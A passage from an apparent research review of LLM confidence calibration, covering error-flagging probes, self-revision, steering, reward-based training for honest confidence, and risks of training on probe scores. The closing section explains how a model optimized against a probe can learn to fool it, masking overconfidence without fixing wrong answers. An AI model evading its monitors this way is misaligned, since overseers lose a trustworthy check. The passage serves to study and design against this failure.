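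Across five sets of questions, this method beat majority vote by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 points, depending on the size of the LLaMA-2 model. On a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, it averaged 77.6%, compared with 76.7% for majority vote and 77.5% for a process reward model. On GSM8K, however, the same R1-Distill model scored 84.0% with the method and 85.3% with a single ordinary trace. The main results have no margins of error, so the abstract's claim that the method "significantly outperforms" the alternatives is too strong.

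Several design differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Chen and colleagues trained their classifier on contrasting true and false continuations of the same reasoning, so it had to learn what distinguishes candidates for the same question. Their system also acts before an early error can spoil later steps, and half of its score comes from token probabilities. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the score with random choice, but this doesn't separate the classifier's contribution from that of the token probabilities.

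Majority vote was also a weaker baseline in their tests. It beat a single trace by 0 to 3.1 points on average, compared with 15 points for Yuan and colleagues' smaller model. Three of the five question sets have only two possible answers, so all wrong traces on a question give the same answer. On open-ended mathematics problems, wrong answers vary, so the right one can win with fewer votes.

Kirin's inconclusive results suggest that pruning traces early may help. For each of 180 hard logic questions, a probe kept two of six traces after 80 tokens, then chose between those two once they finished. Accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 40.6% when the same probe chose among three finished traces. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 12.2 points, and pruning used slightly more tokens (868 per question against 814).

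### Asking the model to revise

A flag could also prompt the model to look for its mistake. Yuan and colleagues asked their models to review their solutions and correct any errors. When the models revised every solution, accuracy fell from 60% to 57% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 70% to 67% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's text describes this as a test of revision triggered by the probe, but its table lists the loss under "always retry". Using the probe to choose between the original and the revision gave the same accuracy as not revising.

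Even a perfect error detector would have helped little. When the researchers used the correct answers to trigger revision only for wrong solutions, accuracy rose by one point. For the smaller model, this means revision fixed one of the 40 wrong solutions in every 100 problems. Revising everything reduced its correct solutions from 60 to 57, so if the same revisions occurred there, it must also have spoiled four right ones. With the detector from the base-rate example, which catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of right answers, the model would on average fix 0.8 solutions and spoil 0.8, leaving accuracy unchanged.

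Chen and colleagues got a slightly better result by revising single steps. If a step's confidence was below 0.5, their system prompted the model to reconsider it without stating that it was wrong. Average accuracy for the smallest LLaMA-2 model rose from 53.3% to 53.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These models are weak at correcting themselves, so flagging a step seems more useful if it leads to outside help, such as a document, a calculator, a stronger model or a person.

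### Correcting the stated confidence

Only people who can read a model's hidden states can use probes to flag its reasoning. The studies above all used models with accessible hidden states, and it is uncertain how well their results carry over to the largest closed models. Outside users of a closed model normally see only its text and sometimes token probabilities, so they would benefit more from a model that states its confidence accurately. Researchers have tried both steering and training to achieve that.

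#### Steering toward a probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar use their accuracy probe, with its output rescaled using separate data, to set the confidence the model should state. In another run, the model states its confidence without solving the problem while they steer its hidden states toward that value. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, the average stated confidence was 66.0% without steering and 48.6% at a steering strength of −0.25, so if the probe predicted about 49% for a question, they would use a strength of roughly −0.25.

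The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama (a factor of 4.0), from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral (10.6) and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen (3.4), although the paper's text gives a range of 4 to 7. The comparison gives steering an advantage, because Miao and Ungar rescaled the probe with labelled data but did not rescale the ordinary ratings. Printing the rescaled probe's estimate would also be simpler than steering the model toward it, especially since each steered rating is an average of 50 samples. The corrected rating also cannot depend on which answer the model gives, because the probe reads only the question.

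#### Training with rewards for honest ratings

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use reinforcement learning to change what the model writes. In one version, the model ends with a stated probability p and receives a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is:

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

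The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being correct. On factual questions, training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model learned more than its average accuracy.

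Describing such a reward in the prompt is not enough to prevent overconfidence. Sarfati and colleagues described the same rule, shifted by a constant, in their forecasting prompts, but their forecaster was still overconfident.

In the other version, Guo and colleagues train the model to write an uncertainty marker while it is still reasoning. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. If q is the probability that the answer is right, and the marker doesn't change the answer, the expected reward is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it. The marker therefore raises the expected reward when q is below about 57%. When the marker appears, a system can retrieve documents before the model has committed to an answer.

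Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% after training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this may be mostly because more responses followed the required format. Only 58.9% of responses ended with the required answer line before training, and nearly all did afterwards. If responses without that line were counted as wrong, accuracy among those with it was about 30% before training and 28.5% after.

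Guo and colleagues also combined the marker with a probe to decide when to retrieve. On a development set, this method flagged 88.2% of the wrong answers for retrieval, and 83.2% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The second figure is less impressive given that about 70% of the trained model's answers to the six sets of questions were wrong. If the development set was similar, about 70% of answers flagged at random would also have been wrong.

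#### Teaching a model how often it succeeds

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often its sampled answers are right. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and fine-tuned the model to write its most common answer followed by that target. Because the samples were graded against an answer key, the targets measure accuracy, not just agreement among the samples.

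The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence. On new questions, the AUROC of its confidence ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli recorded the result as a failure under the plan's rules.

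In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a model trained on shuffled targets. The model nearly always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and those answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups, but not to give accurate probabilities. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points below the original model's. Training on wrong answers is unlikely to be the main cause, because accuracy fell just as much when the training data excluded them. A linear probe on the original model had an AUROC of 0.805 without changing any answers.

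### Would training on probe scores spoil the probe?

A more direct approach would be to fine-tune a model to state the probability that a probe gives. Sarfati and colleagues propose this as a next step and ask whether it would sharpen or degrade the signal. Yuan and colleagues also mention training on probe signals but did not test it. Kirin suggests using probe scores as rewards alongside an answer checker, but warns that a model optimized against a probe can learn to fool it.

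Training a model to match its stated confidence to a probe score can hide overconfidence without correcting it. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 53 with a stated confidence c of 0.95 and a probe score h of 0.20, and the training loss is (c − h)². Training can reduce the loss by lowering c, as intended, or by changing the hidden states so that h rises. In the second case, the mismatch disappears but the answer is still wrong. Researchers can remove this incentive by computing h once from the original model and using it as a fixed target, although the hidden states may still change as a side effect. Rewarding high probe scores would be riskier, because training would then favor any change that raises the score, whether or not the answer improves.

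Even if the probe still works after the training, it would no longer provide an independent check, because the model would have learned to copy it, including its mistakes. If the probe wrongly gives 53 a score of 0.9, the trained model will tend to state 90%, and the detector will find no mismatch.

Training on correctness avoids copying the probe, and limited evidence suggests that the hidden signal can survive such training. In the mathematics experiment of Sarfati and colleagues, a new probe on the calibration-trained model still ranked answers well. It beat the best score that needed no probe by 0.064 AUROC, compared with 0.143 for the original model. The lead may have shrunk because training made the outputs more informative, leaving less for a probe to add.

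After any such training, researchers would have to test both the old probe and a new one on freshly labelled answers, because a new probe doesn't show whether the old one still works. If only the old probe got worse, the hidden states would still contain the information in a different form. If both got worse, the training might have removed the information or made it harder to read. Such changes are plausible because Guo and colleagues found that training with the uncertainty marker altered the later layers considerably, while training for a final rating changed the hidden states much less.
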